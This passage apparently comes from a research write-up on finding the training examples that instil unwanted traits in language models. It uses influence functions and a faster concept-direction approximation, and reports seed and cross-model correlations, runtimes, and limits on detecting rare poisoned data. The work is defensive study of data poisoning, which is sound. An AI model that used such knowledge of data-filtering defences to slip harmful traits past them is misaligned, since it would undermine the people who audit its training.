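The experiment also measured how much influence rankings vary. Between runs of the same model with different random seeds, the scores had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means a little under 60% of the examples in one run's top 10% are also in another's. Between different models, most correlations were 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice, and some were negative for the other two subjects. A defender who computes scores on a different model to save time may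 therefore remove the wrong examples.

The query can be a concept direction instead of a bad answer, as in *Concept Influence*, so a defender could search for a trait they fear before the model has shown it. The method's fastest approximation only measures how far each example's activation lies along that direction. This took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions, and filtering with the faster approximations worked about as well in many of the tests. The defender still has to guess the right trait. Half the examples in each data set were also bad, so the results give little evidence of how well the method would find rare poison.
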